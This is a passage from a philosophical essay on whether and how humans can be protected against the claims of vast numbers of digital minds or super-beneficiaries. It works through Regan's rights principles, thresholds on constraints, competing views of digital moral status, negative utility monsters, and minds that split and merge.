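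The fund might grow too, if digital persons work and pay taxes. But if competition pushed wages down to what a digital worker needs to keep running, there would be little to tax. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on reproduction. The state could issue a fixed number of permits, or require anyone who creates a new person to put up a bond large enough to meet that person's needs.

A bond is the fairer of these two limits, since it lets the population grow as long as somebody pays for the growth. It also makes the creator pay before anyone exists who could be left to die. But neither a bond nor a permit helps once the 20 million digital persons exist. The state then has to choose which innocent people to save, and Regan had rules for such choices.

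### Regan's rules for unavoidable harm

Regan thought the duty to treat individuals with respect has no exceptions, but that the duty not to harm them does. The main exceptions are for what he called prevention cases, in which some innocent individual will suffer harm whatever anyone does.

Under the miniride principle (short for "minimize overriding"), as Rowlands sets it out, if we must harm either many innocent individuals or a few, and each would suffer a comparable harm, we should harm the few. Suppose a cave-in traps fifty miners at the bottom of a mine and one in the shaft above them. Rescuers can reach the fifty in time only by setting off an explosion that will kill the one. If they dig him out instead, the fifty will die. Regan would have them save the fifty, because all fifty-one have an equal right not to suffer harm, and saving the one would give his right more weight than the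 others'.

The worse-off principle applies when the harms are not comparable. If harming the few would leave them worse off than any of the many would otherwise be, we should harm the many. Suppose we can save one person from death only by letting 999 others catch a flu that won't kill them. Regan would save the one. Nobody suffers 999 cases of flu, so we have to compare each case separately with the death. Regan rejected the simpler rule of minimizing total harm to innocents because he thought it treated individuals as receptacles of harms and benefits.

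Regan's most famous example is a lifeboat that holds four normal adult humans and a dog but can support only four of them. If nobody goes overboard, they will all drown. Regan would throw out the dog. According to Abbate, in *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations*, his reason was that death is worse for an individual the more opportunities for satisfaction it takes away, and a human normally has more of these than a dog.

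In a 1985 letter to The New York Review of Books, Regan added that numbers make no difference here. He wrote that it would not be wrong to throw a million dogs overboard to save the four humans, or to throw a million humans overboard to save one dog if each human would lose less by dying than the dog would.

Edwards thinks this gives up the claim that dogs and humans have equal inherent value. But Rowlands explains how Regan could avoid this. Respecting equal rights requires counting equal harms equally and unequal harms unequally. A man with flu and a dying man can have equal rights, and a doctor who treated the dying man first wouldn't be calling the other inferior. Daniel Kary proposes instead that one should save the human because the human's possible experiences have greater intrinsic value. *Rejecting an Additive Solution to Regan's Lifeboat Case* (2024) argues against this. A solution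 that added the value of experiences to the value of individuals would also abandon Regan's claim that the two have no common scale.

Regan's rules don't permit anyone to create a danger so that the rules will apply. In the same letter, he distinguished the dog in the lifeboat, which runs the same risk as everyone else, from a dog in a laboratory, which scientists force to bear a risk that would otherwise fall on others. So a super-beneficiary with a failing power supply can't demand the electricity that is keeping a human alive if that human isn't already in danger.

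Singer replied that this difference doesn't always exist. If a fatal virus infected both dogs and humans, and the only way to save any of them was a lethal experiment on some, the dogs would already be at risk. Regan would then have to allow the experiment, even on a million dogs to spare one human. Singer also cited Dale Jamieson's point that we don't ask whether people or animals fell into the water or were pushed before we pull them out.

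That point matters for the overstretched state. A reckless programmer may have wronged everyone by creating 10 million persons nobody could support. But the new persons are as innocent as those who were already there, and it would be hard to justify letting them die because of how they were created.

### A super-beneficiary in the lifeboat

These rules apply to any subject-of-a-life, though Regan didn't discuss digital minds when he stated them. The table compares what the rules imply with what a utilitarian would do when only one side can avoid a loss.

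| One side | The other side | Utilitarian saves | Regan's rules save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 human, who would lose 50 | 1 million digital persons, who would each lose 1 | the digital persons | the human |
| 1,000 humans, who would each lose 50 | 2 million digital persons, who would each lose 50 | the digital persons | the digital persons |
| 1 million humans, who would each lose 50 | 1 super-beneficiary, which would lose 5,000 | the humans | the super-beneficiary |

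In the top row, the utilitarian compares the human's loss of 50 with the digital persons' total loss of a million. The worse-off principle protects the human despite these many small losses, because none of the digital persons loses nearly as much as the human does. This protection would be valuable if billions of digital minds each wanted to run a little faster.

The middle row shows the choice the state faces when its fund runs short. If death is a comparable harm for humans and digital persons, the miniride principle favours the 2 million, just as it favoured the fifty miners. Regan's objection to aggregation therefore doesn't help humans when they compete with a much larger population of individuals with similar lives.

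The bottom row is the most surprising. A million humans would lose 50 million units in total by dying, so even a utilitarian with no special concern for humans would save them. Regan's rules favour the super-beneficiary because it would lose more by dying than any one human would. The case repeats his example of a million humans and one dog, but with a being that could actually have more to lose. *Regan Answered* objects that the rights view permits any amount of total harm to prevent one slightly greater individual harm. The objection is fair in such cases, and here humans would suffer the harm.

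Regan might reply that the super-beneficiary is not worse off, because it has already had a far better life. The wording of the worse-off principle leaves some room for this, since it compares how badly off individuals would be. But Regan's verdict in the original lifeboat case depends on comparing what each individual would lose by dying. If past welfare also counted, the humans might be better off than the dog even if they drowned, and Regan would have to save the dog.

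The difference between losses and levels matters even more when the super-beneficiary would survive. Suppose it has 5,000 units ahead of it and would lose 100 by slowing down, while a human would lose her last 50 units by dying. The super-beneficiary's loss is larger, but it would still have 4,900 units left, while the human would have none. Regan could justify saving the human by comparing what each would have left, without giving up his verdict about the dog. He would then need to explain why we should sometimes compare losses and sometimes compare what remains.

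Abbate raises a different doubt about comparing losses. In the 2004 preface, Regan claimed that the highest satisfaction comes from thinking impartially about moral choices. Abbate argues that Regan's view favours people who enjoy such reasoning over people who find satisfaction in caring for particular others. It also favours the privileged, because oppression takes away opportunities for satisfaction and so makes the victim's death seem a smaller loss. Abbate concludes that Regan should stop comparing the value of different lives.

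If he did, the super-beneficiary would lose its advantage over a single human, since neither death would count as the greater harm. It would also lose its advantage over a million humans, because the miniride principle would favour saving the million. But the 2 million digital persons would still take priority over the 1,000 humans. To avoid that result too, one could follow the philosopher John Taurek, who would toss a coin to decide whether one person or five others should get a scarce drug, so that each person has an equal chance. The humans would then have a 50% chance of being saved, however many digital persons there were. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* allows that a coin toss may be right when the groups are nearly the same size, but not when one is much larger. Most people would agree, at least when everyone is human.

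### May humans protect themselves?

Regan's liberty principle also gives individuals a right to look after themselves. Provided that everyone involved is treated with respect and there are no special considerations, an innocent individual may act to avoid becoming worse off, even if this harms other innocents. Rowlands adds that one may harm innocents only to avoid becoming worse off than those innocents would be. A sadist might be worse off without anyone to torture, but that doesn't permit torture.

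Suppose a woman refuses to share her solar panels with a super-beneficiary that wants to think faster. She will freeze to death without them. The liberty principle seems to support her, because sharing would leave her with no future, while her refusal still leaves the super-beneficiary with a long and happy one. She can also say that the panels are hers. To illustrate a special consideration, Rowlands says that one may not steal a neighbour's Mercedes merely to avoid being worse off than the neighbour.

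If the super-beneficiary will die without the electricity, the liberty principle helps her less. The super-beneficiary would lose 5,000 units and she would lose 50, so hers would not be the greater harm. Her ownership of the panels might still decide the case in her favor, but then her protection would come from property rights and not from the liberty principle. If the super-beneficiary owned the panels, the same reasoning would require her to leave them alone.

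She may have more freedom if the digital mind is a threat to her. According to the lecture notes *Jamieson on Regan's Rights Theory*, Regan allowed people to harm even an innocent attacker, such as a child or a lion, in self-defence. A digital mind that was unknowingly draining her ventilator's battery might be such a threat, but one that offered employers cheaper labour would not be, even if it left her unable to earn a living.

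The liberty principle can work against human workers. Rowlands says that a person may compete for a job even if the losing candidate ends up in poverty. He also explains why Regan thought consumers could stop buying meat even if this ruined farmers. People who go into business accept the risk of failure, and no one owes them customers. This is a special consideration, so the worse-off principle doesn't apply. A digital worker could make the same argument to a human whose wages it had driven down. But the argument is weaker if she has no other way to survive, because she hardly chose to compete.

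She might then ask for help, but Regan's original theory gives her little right to it. On his view, as Warren explains, rights create a duty to help those threatened by other moral agents. Jamieson objected that people also have a right to rescue from avalanches and falling trees. A market that nobody controls is somewhat like an avalanche, and so is a solar storm that cuts off a million digital minds. If Jamieson is right, both the worker and the minds have a claim to help, and the state again has to decide how much each should get.

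### When enough is at stake

The discussion so far has treated the constraint against killing someone to benefit others as holding however much good the killing would do. Many people who believe in constraints, including McMahan, think they give way at some point, which philosophers call the threshold. Nozick left open whether one may violate constraints to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror".

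The threshold for justifying a small harm is low. Abbate, in *Animal Rights and the Duty to Harm*, cites Thomson's view that you ought to kick someone in the shins if that is the only way to save four lives. In another of Abbate's examples, Mary, who has a severe cognitive disability, is pouring away a medicine that could save a hundred people, and Sam can stop her only by tackling her. Abbate thinks Sam may tackle her, but that it would be wrong to kill someone to prevent a billion headaches.

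Suppose one may kill an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 lives. If each life contains 50 units of welfare, one might set the threshold at 50,000 units. Now imagine a woman who refuses to leave the site of a planned data centre. The builder can run a million happy digital minds there, each with 50 units, but only if he kills her. He would create 50 million units, 1,000 times the threshold. Even if the threshold were raised to a million lives, or 50 million units, he could exceed it by making the building slightly larger.

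This result is a problem because the threshold was meant for catastrophes, and here everyone who exists will be fine if the builder builds nothing. Building digital minds could routinely produce astronomical gains in welfare, and a constraint with a welfare threshold would then protect hardly anyone.

An absolute constraint against killing the innocent would protect the woman completely, but it would also forbid killing one person to save a billion. It would also need a rule about risk, since even building a hospital slightly raises the chance that somebody will die in an accident. If every such risk counts as a violation, no one can build anything. If small risks don't count, defenders of the constraint have to say how small they must be and why they don't add up. Abbate tries to make respect the absolute requirement, while allowing that harming someone is sometimes compatible with respecting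 them. This handles Mary's case well, but for killings, the question of where the threshold lies becomes a question about what respect allows.

Another reply is to limit which claims can be added together, counting a claim against the woman's life only if the person making it also has something very serious at stake. The billion headaches would then never add up to a death, and neither would the benefit of making a billion digital minds slightly faster. On this view, the planned minds have no claims, because they will never exist if the builder leaves her alone. But a million existing digital persons facing deletion would have claims as serious as hers, and this limit would allow those claims to be added together.

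The most promising reply, at least to the builder, fits the original idea of a catastrophe by counting only the harms that a violation would prevent and ignoring the benefits it would create. Abbate defends something like this reply in a real case. Impossible Foods fed 188 rats an ingredient of its plant-based burger to test the ingredient's safety. Abbate argues that the tests might have been permissible, or even obligatory, because the burger could keep far more animals from being born into miserable lives on factory farms. The pleasure of eating the burgers isn't part of the justification. Likewise, the builder could not appeal to the happiness of the minds he planned to create.

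This reply may not protect the woman if the builder first starts the million minds on a temporary power supply and then announces that they will all die unless he can use her land. He is then asking to prevent a million deaths. One could hold him responsible and make him give up everything he owns to save them, but if that isn't enough, the minds are still innocent and about to die. A single mind capable of superhuman suffering could also reach the threshold if its agony were bad enough. Anyone who wants to protect the woman by counting only harms therefore has a strong reason to make the builder secure a permanent power supply before he starts any minds, because refusing him permission at that stage would harm none of them.

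## Can humans be protected without devaluing digital welfare?

If a builder is not allowed to kill a woman to make room for a million happy digital minds, he might complain that anyone who stops him is treating the minds' happiness as worthless. Whether he is right depends on what it means to devalue welfare.

### Ignoring, discounting and limiting

"Devaluing" digital welfare could mean at least three things:

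- ignoring it, which is to give it no weight at all;
- discounting it, which is to give it less weight than the same amount of human welfare;
- limiting it, which is to give it full weight but refuse to let any amount of it justify killing a person or violating certain other protections.

Suppose a doctor can cure either a human's headache, which would add 10 units of welfare, or a digital mind's. If she ignores digital welfare, she will cure the human even if curing the digital mind would add 10,000 units. If she discounts digital welfare to a tenth of its value, she will cure the digital mind only if that would add more than 100. If she counts digital welfare fully but limits what she may do to promote it, she will cure the digital mind if that would add 11, but she won't kill the human to cure a billion digital headaches.

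Ignoring or discounting digital welfare devalues it. There is a good case that limiting what may be done to promote it does not, because the same limit applies to human welfare. Aunt Bea's nephew may not kill her to benefit a children's hospital, but this doesn't imply that the children's happiness is worth less than hers. We can test a rule by swapping the humans and the digital minds in an example. If the verdict stays the same, the rule doesn't rank one kind of welfare below the other.

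Digital welfare can count for a great deal even if there are limits on what people may do to increase it. A critic could object that the builder may not kill the woman whether his site would hold one million minds or two, so the second million seems to count for nothing. But if an engineer finds two unclaimed power sources and has time to connect only one, she should choose the one that keeps two million existing minds running over the one that keeps one million running. The limit would amount to ignoring digital welfare only if it covered everything, so that no amount of digital happiness could outweigh even a human's wish for a quieter street.

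Another objection is that the same rule can burden the two sides unequally. Humans own nearly everything when digital minds arrive, so a rule against taking others' property restricts the newcomers far more. This is a fair objection to strong property rights, since arriving first is a matter of luck. It is weaker against the rule against killing, which might protect more digital persons than humans because digital minds are easy and often profitable to delete.

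The swap also exposes a rule under which people could delete a digital person whenever that raised total welfare, but could never kill a human for the same reason. People who followed this rule could count digital welfare in full and still treat digital minds as receptacles. A view about protecting humans therefore has to specify both how much digital welfare counts and who is protected from being killed to raise the total. Four views differ on these two questions.

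| View | Weight of digital welfare | Whom the limit protects |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity only for living persons | None, because machines have no welfare | Humans and perhaps some other animals |
| Equal dignity for all persons | Full | Human and digital persons |
| Constraints for persons, sums for simpler minds | Full | Human and digital persons, but no simpler minds |
| Graded status | Depends on the mind's status | Beings of higher status more than others |

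### Dignity only for living persons

Hanna and Kazim (2021), in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, defend a broadly Kantian view on which no machine can have dignity. They hold that a person's value is categorically higher than any price, pleasure or satisfied preference, so no quantity of these could add up to it. To show that such a value exists, they borrow a proof from the mathematician Georg Cantor. Cantor showed that any endless list of decimals omits at least one, because he could construct a decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. Hanna and Kazim think one could likewise list every economic or instrumental value and then find a value above them all.

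The mathematics does not support this. The new number Cantor constructs is missing from the list, but it need not be larger than the numbers on it. Hanna and Kazim also describe a person's value as a transfinite cardinal quantity and say that saving two persons is twice as good as saving one. But in Cantor's arithmetic, doubling an infinite cardinal leaves it unchanged.

Hanna and Kazim also give a moral argument. They think that someone who doubts dignity exists will still say he could not rationally consent to being beheaded for the colour of his skin, and that any good reason he gives will presuppose his own dignity. But his reason might just be that he wants to live. If the argument does work, it seems to work for a digital person as well, who could hardly consent to deletion for being made of silicon.

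Hanna and Kazim would answer that no machine could sincerely refuse, because consciousness is a form of life. They think a conscious mind extends through the whole of a living body and cannot exist without one. On their view, even a perfect computer emulation of a human brain would not be conscious. They do think that great apes, and perhaps dolphins, are persons, morally equivalent to young children.

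If digital systems cannot be conscious, there is no digital welfare to devalue, and the first premise of the super-beneficiary argument is false. Someone can hold this view without prejudice against machines, because it is a claim about what can be conscious. But if the view is wrong, people who act on it will ignore the welfare of every digital mind.

#### Is there a relevant difference?

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that some possible AIs deserve as much moral consideration as humans:

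1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why.
2. There could be AIs that do not differ from humans in any relevant respect.
3. So there could be AIs that deserve a similar degree of consideration to humans.

They propose that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant, and that a being's body matters only through its effects on these. Hanna and Kazim would reject the second premise, partly because of John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone produces fluent Chinese answers by following rules without understanding the language. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that Searle himself saw no reason in principle why a machine could not understand Chinese.

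They also imagine replacing a small part of someone's brain with an artificial part that contributes exactly the same to her psychology. She would surely keep her rights. If surgeons repeated this until nothing biological remained, the result would be an artificial being with the rights of a human. Hanna and Kazim could say that her consciousness would fade as the parts were replaced, which would mean the new parts did not contribute the same as the old ones. The argument therefore doesn't establish whether consciousness requires life.

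Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, avoid that dispute by considering two beings with the same conscious experience and functionality. The two have the same moral status whatever they are made of, under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, and however they came into existence, under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare favouring one substrate to favouring one skin colour. On origins, they note that even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other.

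These principles rule out denying dignity to a conscious digital person just because it is not alive. But they apply only to beings that are alike in function and experience, which includes a faithful brain emulation but not a super-beneficiary with pleasures no human can feel. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some digital minds will differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's, so treating them differently need not be discrimination. They add that this does not justify neglecting a mind for having greater needs than a human.

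#### Favouring one's own kind

Someone could put humans first without devaluing digital welfare, just as a father can feed his own children first without thinking that other children's hunger matters less. In *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals*, Milburn (2017) writes that Nozick, reviewing Regan's book, suggested that members of any species may give each other more weight than a neutral observer would. Nozick conceded that his arguments for this were weak.

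This kind of partiality discounts digital welfare, but humans could apply it without claiming that digital welfare is worth less from a neutral standpoint. However, digital minds could apply the same discount to humans, and they might have most of the world's wealth when they did. Partiality towards one's own community would not reliably favour humans either. Shulman and Bostrom observe that people may have closer ties to the AI they work with every day than to a human stranger on the other side of the world. They also mention contractarian theories, on which a party's fair share can depend on its bargaining power. Such a theory would justify a large share for humans while they were strong, but not after they lost that power, when they would most need the protection.

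Doubt about whether a system is conscious is a better reason to give its apparent welfare less weight. If there is a 10% chance that a system has 50 units of welfare at stake, the expected stake is 5 units. This does not devalue digital welfare, because doctors could reason the same way about a human patient who may have permanently lost consciousness. But discounting for doubt can still lead to serious mistakes. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma*, warns that if it is debatable whether AIs are persons, treating them as persons risks sacrificing real human interests for nothing, and not doing so risks terrible wrongs against them. He and Garza had earlier recommended not building AIs whose moral status is unclear.

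### Equal dignity for all persons

Suppose a company runs Mira, a digital person who drafts contracts. If she has the same dignity as a human, her employers may not delete her when a cheaper model comes out, force her to work, or rewrite her desires without her consent. For the same reason, scientists may not give a brain emulation simulated dementia to find a cure, even if the cure would help a million humans. The limit on what people may do to increase welfare protects humans from digital minds and digital persons from humans, so the view passes the swap test.

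Schwitzgebel and Garza think that the creators of a human-like AI would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because it owes its existence to them, much as a child does to its parents.

Beings with equal dignity can have different amounts to lose. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a woman of eighty with ten years left to live, and an artificial twin just like her with a thousand years left. They say the twin's destruction would arguably be the greater tragedy. Someone who could rescue only one might therefore be justified in saving the twin, but killing the woman to extend the twin's life would still be wrong.

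The view needs a further explanation of why human infants have dignity, since they are not yet rational or autonomous. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention two proposals: infants might have full status because they belong to a kind whose members are normally rational, or because they stand in a suitable relationship to someone who already has status. Both proposals could also cover an immature digital person whom others were raising, but they would not easily cover a mind engineered to feel bliss without ever thinking.

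Because this view gives digital welfare full weight, humans could still lose nearly everything without anyone violating their dignity. One remedy is to avoid creating the competitors. Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, held that substrate is morally irrelevant, but also that we ought not to create new beings that we expect to harm the interests of existing persons. This rule does not discount anyone's welfare, because the minds do not exist when people decide against making them. Existing digital persons could also invoke the rule against newcomers. However, it would need a narrow definition of harm, or it would forbid having a child who might one day compete for someone's job.

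Shulman and Bostrom also point out that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The comparison with elderly and disabled people is the most useful, because a state that pays for a patient's dialysis is not ranking him above his healthy neighbours. The rhinos are a less reassuring precedent, since conservationists mostly want the species to survive and may not mind which individuals do.

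### Constraints for persons, sums for simpler minds

Equal dignity for persons does not settle how to treat minds that can feel but are not persons. One answer is Nozick's slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", which means that people should maximise the total welfare of animals but may not sacrifice persons to do so. In *Constraints and Animals*, Nozick insisted that animals count for something, while admitting that this is difficult to prove, just as it is difficult to prove that people do.

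Nozick did not endorse the slogan. Milburn shows that he introduced the position as "too minimal" and soon decided that utilitarianism was incomplete even for animals. He worried, among other things, that the law might not address cruelty to them. But many people seem to hold the view the slogan describes, and it extends easily to digital minds. Nozick thought persons are distinguished by their ability to guide their lives by an overall conception of how they want to live. By this standard, a digital mind would have rights if it had this ability, but not if all it did was contentedly sort email.

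The view fully counts the welfare of simple minds, but it treats them as receptacles of value, as Regan feared. It implies that people ought to delete a batch of blissful minds whenever a slightly happier batch could replace it. It would also give companies a reason to design minds just below the level of persons, so that the companies could delete them freely.

Treating persons as ends might also protect them less than expected. The constraint against killing doesn't determine who gets power from a public generator, so a woman on a ventilator could be left to die so that the power can go to a thousand simple digital minds, even though the theory regards those minds as receptacles. Defenders of the theory could also give persons priority in rescues, but they would then be discounting the simple minds' welfare.

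### Graded status

Another approach treats moral status as a matter of degree. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, Shelly Kagan would multiply the weight of an interest by the status of the being that has it, and would base status on psychological capacities and potential. Suppose a human has a status of 1, a mouse-like digital mind 0.1 and a super-patient 5. If each feels 10 units of pain, their pains count for 10, 1 and 50.

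Kagan's view is compatible with both non-discrimination principles, because a mouse and an exact digital copy of its mind would get the same multiplier. It still discounts some welfare, because equal amounts can get different weights. The view can protect humans from being outweighed by enormous numbers of very simple digital minds. But it also gives human welfare only a fifth of the weight of a super-patient's, and someone who relies on graded status to put humans above simple minds has little ground to object when it puts a greater mind above humans.

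Protection against being sacrificed could also come in degrees. McMahan, who thinks the constraint against killing is stronger for beings of higher status, discussed this possibility in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). Most people believe that humans with severe cognitive disabilities are as inviolable as anyone else, and some philosophers have used this belief to challenge how people treat animals with similar capacities. If inviolability did rise with cognitive capacity, it might keep rising above the human level. It could then be permissible to sacrifice a human for "supra-persons" in circumstances where it would be wrong to sacrifice a supra-person for humans.

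Nicholas Agar, who opposes creating such beings, fears that they could justifiably sacrifice humans for great opportunities as well as in emergencies. If he is right, the woman on the builder's land could not save herself by arguing that only preventing harm counts, because the builder would reply that this rule holds only between equals.

#### Can anyone have more than full status?

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being might matter more than a human. It might have far more of something that already matters, such as rationality or the capacity for pleasure. It might have some morally important property that humans lack and cannot conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Or it might be unclear how many individuals it is.

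Schwitzgebel's reply to the first possibility is the best defence against super-patients. He points out that people do not normally give more consideration to those who feel more joy and suffering than others, or to those who are unusually rational. People seem to think that being above some threshold is enough for full and equal status, as in Allegri's proposal about inherent value. On that view, a superhuman mind would have the same status as us.

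Equal formal status does not protect humans against super-beneficiaries. Schwitzgebel notes that a being with equal formal status might still deserve more weight in practice, just as utilitarians often put humans before mice because humans have richer experiences. He also allows that a large enough difference in degree could become a difference in kind.

The threshold doesn't protect humans from the claims of a mind with the inconceivable property. Anyone who thinks the capacities for pleasure and moral thought both raise a being's status has no clear reason to think no other property does. But humans couldn't check whether a mind that claimed to have such a property really had it. That is a strong practical reason not to sacrifice anyone on the basis of that claim, even if it might be true.

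### The negative utility monster

Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, replaces Nozick's happy monster with one that suffers, called NUM. NUM is extremely long-lived, cannot be killed and is in constant, terrible pain. Suppose people find a great pile of unowned resources, and anything that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare NUM a year of agony. A utilitarian would give NUM everything. Chappell thinks this is very plausibly right, and that it shows it is not absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's.

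If NUM is digital, the case is a good test of whether someone devalues digital welfare. A person who would give the pile to a human in NUM's position, but not to a digital mind whose agony she believed was just as real, is ignoring or discounting digital welfare. A limit on what she may do to promote digital welfare would not give her a reason to refuse, because helping NUM would not require her to kill or rob anyone.

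People who would devote resources to relieving vast digital suffering face the harder question of why vast digital happiness doesn't have an equally strong claim on those resources.

Chappell offers two explanations. The first is that there may be a limit to how well any single life can go. Most people would be foolish to give up fifty more good years for a coin toss between a hundred years and instant death, perhaps because a normal lifespan is enough to complete the projects that matter most to them. Suffering has no comparable limit. So when people imagine Nozick's monster, they may picture someone who gains only a little from everyone else's ruin. This explanation is less convincing for digital minds. A digital mind might have a project that takes ten thousand years, and a limit on the welfare of each mind puts no limit on the total welfare of a million minds.

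The other explanation is prioritarian. A benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and NUM is the worst-off individual in existence. This does not devalue digital welfare, because the same priority would go to a miserable digital mind over a happy human. But it protects humans only modestly. On the square-root version of prioritarianism, a unit of welfare for a human at level 10 counts about 22 times as much as a unit for a super-beneficiary at level 5,000. A super-beneficiary that gained 100 units for each unit the human gained would still come first.

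Giving priority to the worse off can also go too far. Chappell mentions Theron Pummer's "Priority Monster", an individual so badly off that giving it even slight relief could justify great harm to everyone else. So someone who gives strong priority to suffering still needs a limit on what people may do to relieve it.

Chappell then supposes that the unowned pile is gone and NUM can get further relief only by taking resources from people, some of whom will die without them. He grants that the utilitarian verdict is much less obvious here but thinks it defensible, and suspects that his critics are biased towards whoever has the resources at the start. The charge seems fair about luxuries, since it is hard to see why someone's second home should outweigh a century of agony. It is less persuasive about killing, because a person's claim not to be killed doesn't depend on having had a lucky start.

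A consistent position could therefore give more weight to relieving suffering than to creating happiness, require people to give up much of what they own to relieve suffering, and still forbid killing for that purpose, at least short of catastrophe. But the same rules have to protect humans and digital minds. If a digital mind's bliss can't justify leaving a human in agony, then the happiness of eight billion humans can't justify leaving a digital mind in agony either.

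### Minds that split and merge

All the views that protect persons assume that we can tell how many persons there are. In the blog post *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015), Schwitzgebel suggested that individual rights are an appealing answer to the utility monster but have trouble with the "fission-fusion monster", which can divide into many and merge again. He develops the idea in the draft paper *Strange Intelligence* (2026), which assumes that AI persons could be conscious and deserve rights equal to ours.

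*New in Draft*, an excerpt from that paper, describes an imaginary AI person called Shriya who duplicates herself. The duplicate seems to deserve the same rights, and perhaps half of Shriya's money. But if duplicates can vote, a rich AI person could make a million of them just before an election. A seven-year waiting period would only postpone the problem. Even if each AI person could split only once a year, their population could grow about a thousandfold in a decade.

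Running speed complicates the count further. A hundred duplicates running at a hundredth of human speed together have as much experience in a year as one human. They get a hundred votes if each counts as a person, but only one if votes are allotted by amount of experience. Under the second rule, a mind that ran a hundred times faster than a human could claim a hundred votes.

Rescues raise the same difficulty. Suppose rescuers who follow Regan's rule of harming the few rather than the many can save either fifty humans or one digital mind. By that rule, they should save the humans. But if the mind splits into a hundred just before they arrive, it seems they should save the hundred instead. Splitting would then be an unfair way to gain priority, although afterwards there may really be a hundred individuals who want to live.

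A utilitarian who adds up the welfare of persons faces a problem even before a person splits into many. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* describes six people sharing a pie, one slice each. The first slice gives a person 32 units of enjoyment, and every further slice gives half as much as the one before. One of the six will split into a hundred people next week, and on one theory of identity, those hundred already exist and share a single body until then. If the other five give that person their slices, they lose 160 units, but each of the hundred gains 31, for a total gain of 3,100. The utilitarian should therefore give the whole pie to the person who will split.

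A utilitarian can reply that there is only one pleasure to count, even if several minds share it, provided she counts pleasures and not the people who have them. J. J. C. Smart took this approach when he described people as "buckets into which happiness can be poured". So the theory most open to Regan's complaint handles this case best. But it also needs a way to tell where one mind ends and another begins. *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* considers the possibility that all the people of China form a collective mind. If they do, it is unclear whether China minus one inessential person is a further mind whose welfare counts separately. Adding up pleasures would not be straightforward if many overlapping minds shared them.

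These puzzles affect some protections much more than others. We need to know only that somebody would suffer to know that torturing a fission-fusion monster is wrong, but we need to know how many individuals there are to divide votes, money or places in a lifeboat. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes duplicates might have to share their own voting power with them. Humans would probably accept this rule if they could copy themselves, so it passes the swap test. It also doesn't discount anybody's welfare, since a duplicate with a thousandth of a vote can still have a full claim to relief from pain.

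Schwitzgebel also considers designing AI persons to reproduce as slowly and expensively as humans do, so that they would fit existing institutions. That would keep their numbers manageable, though they might find it needlessly restrictive.

Merging would need rules as well. Suppose Shriya and her duplicate agree to merge after a year, but the duplicate spends that year raising their child and no longer wants to merge. If the duplicate has become a separate person with the same dignity as a human, Shriya may not force her to merge, even if the combined mind would be happier than the two of them together.
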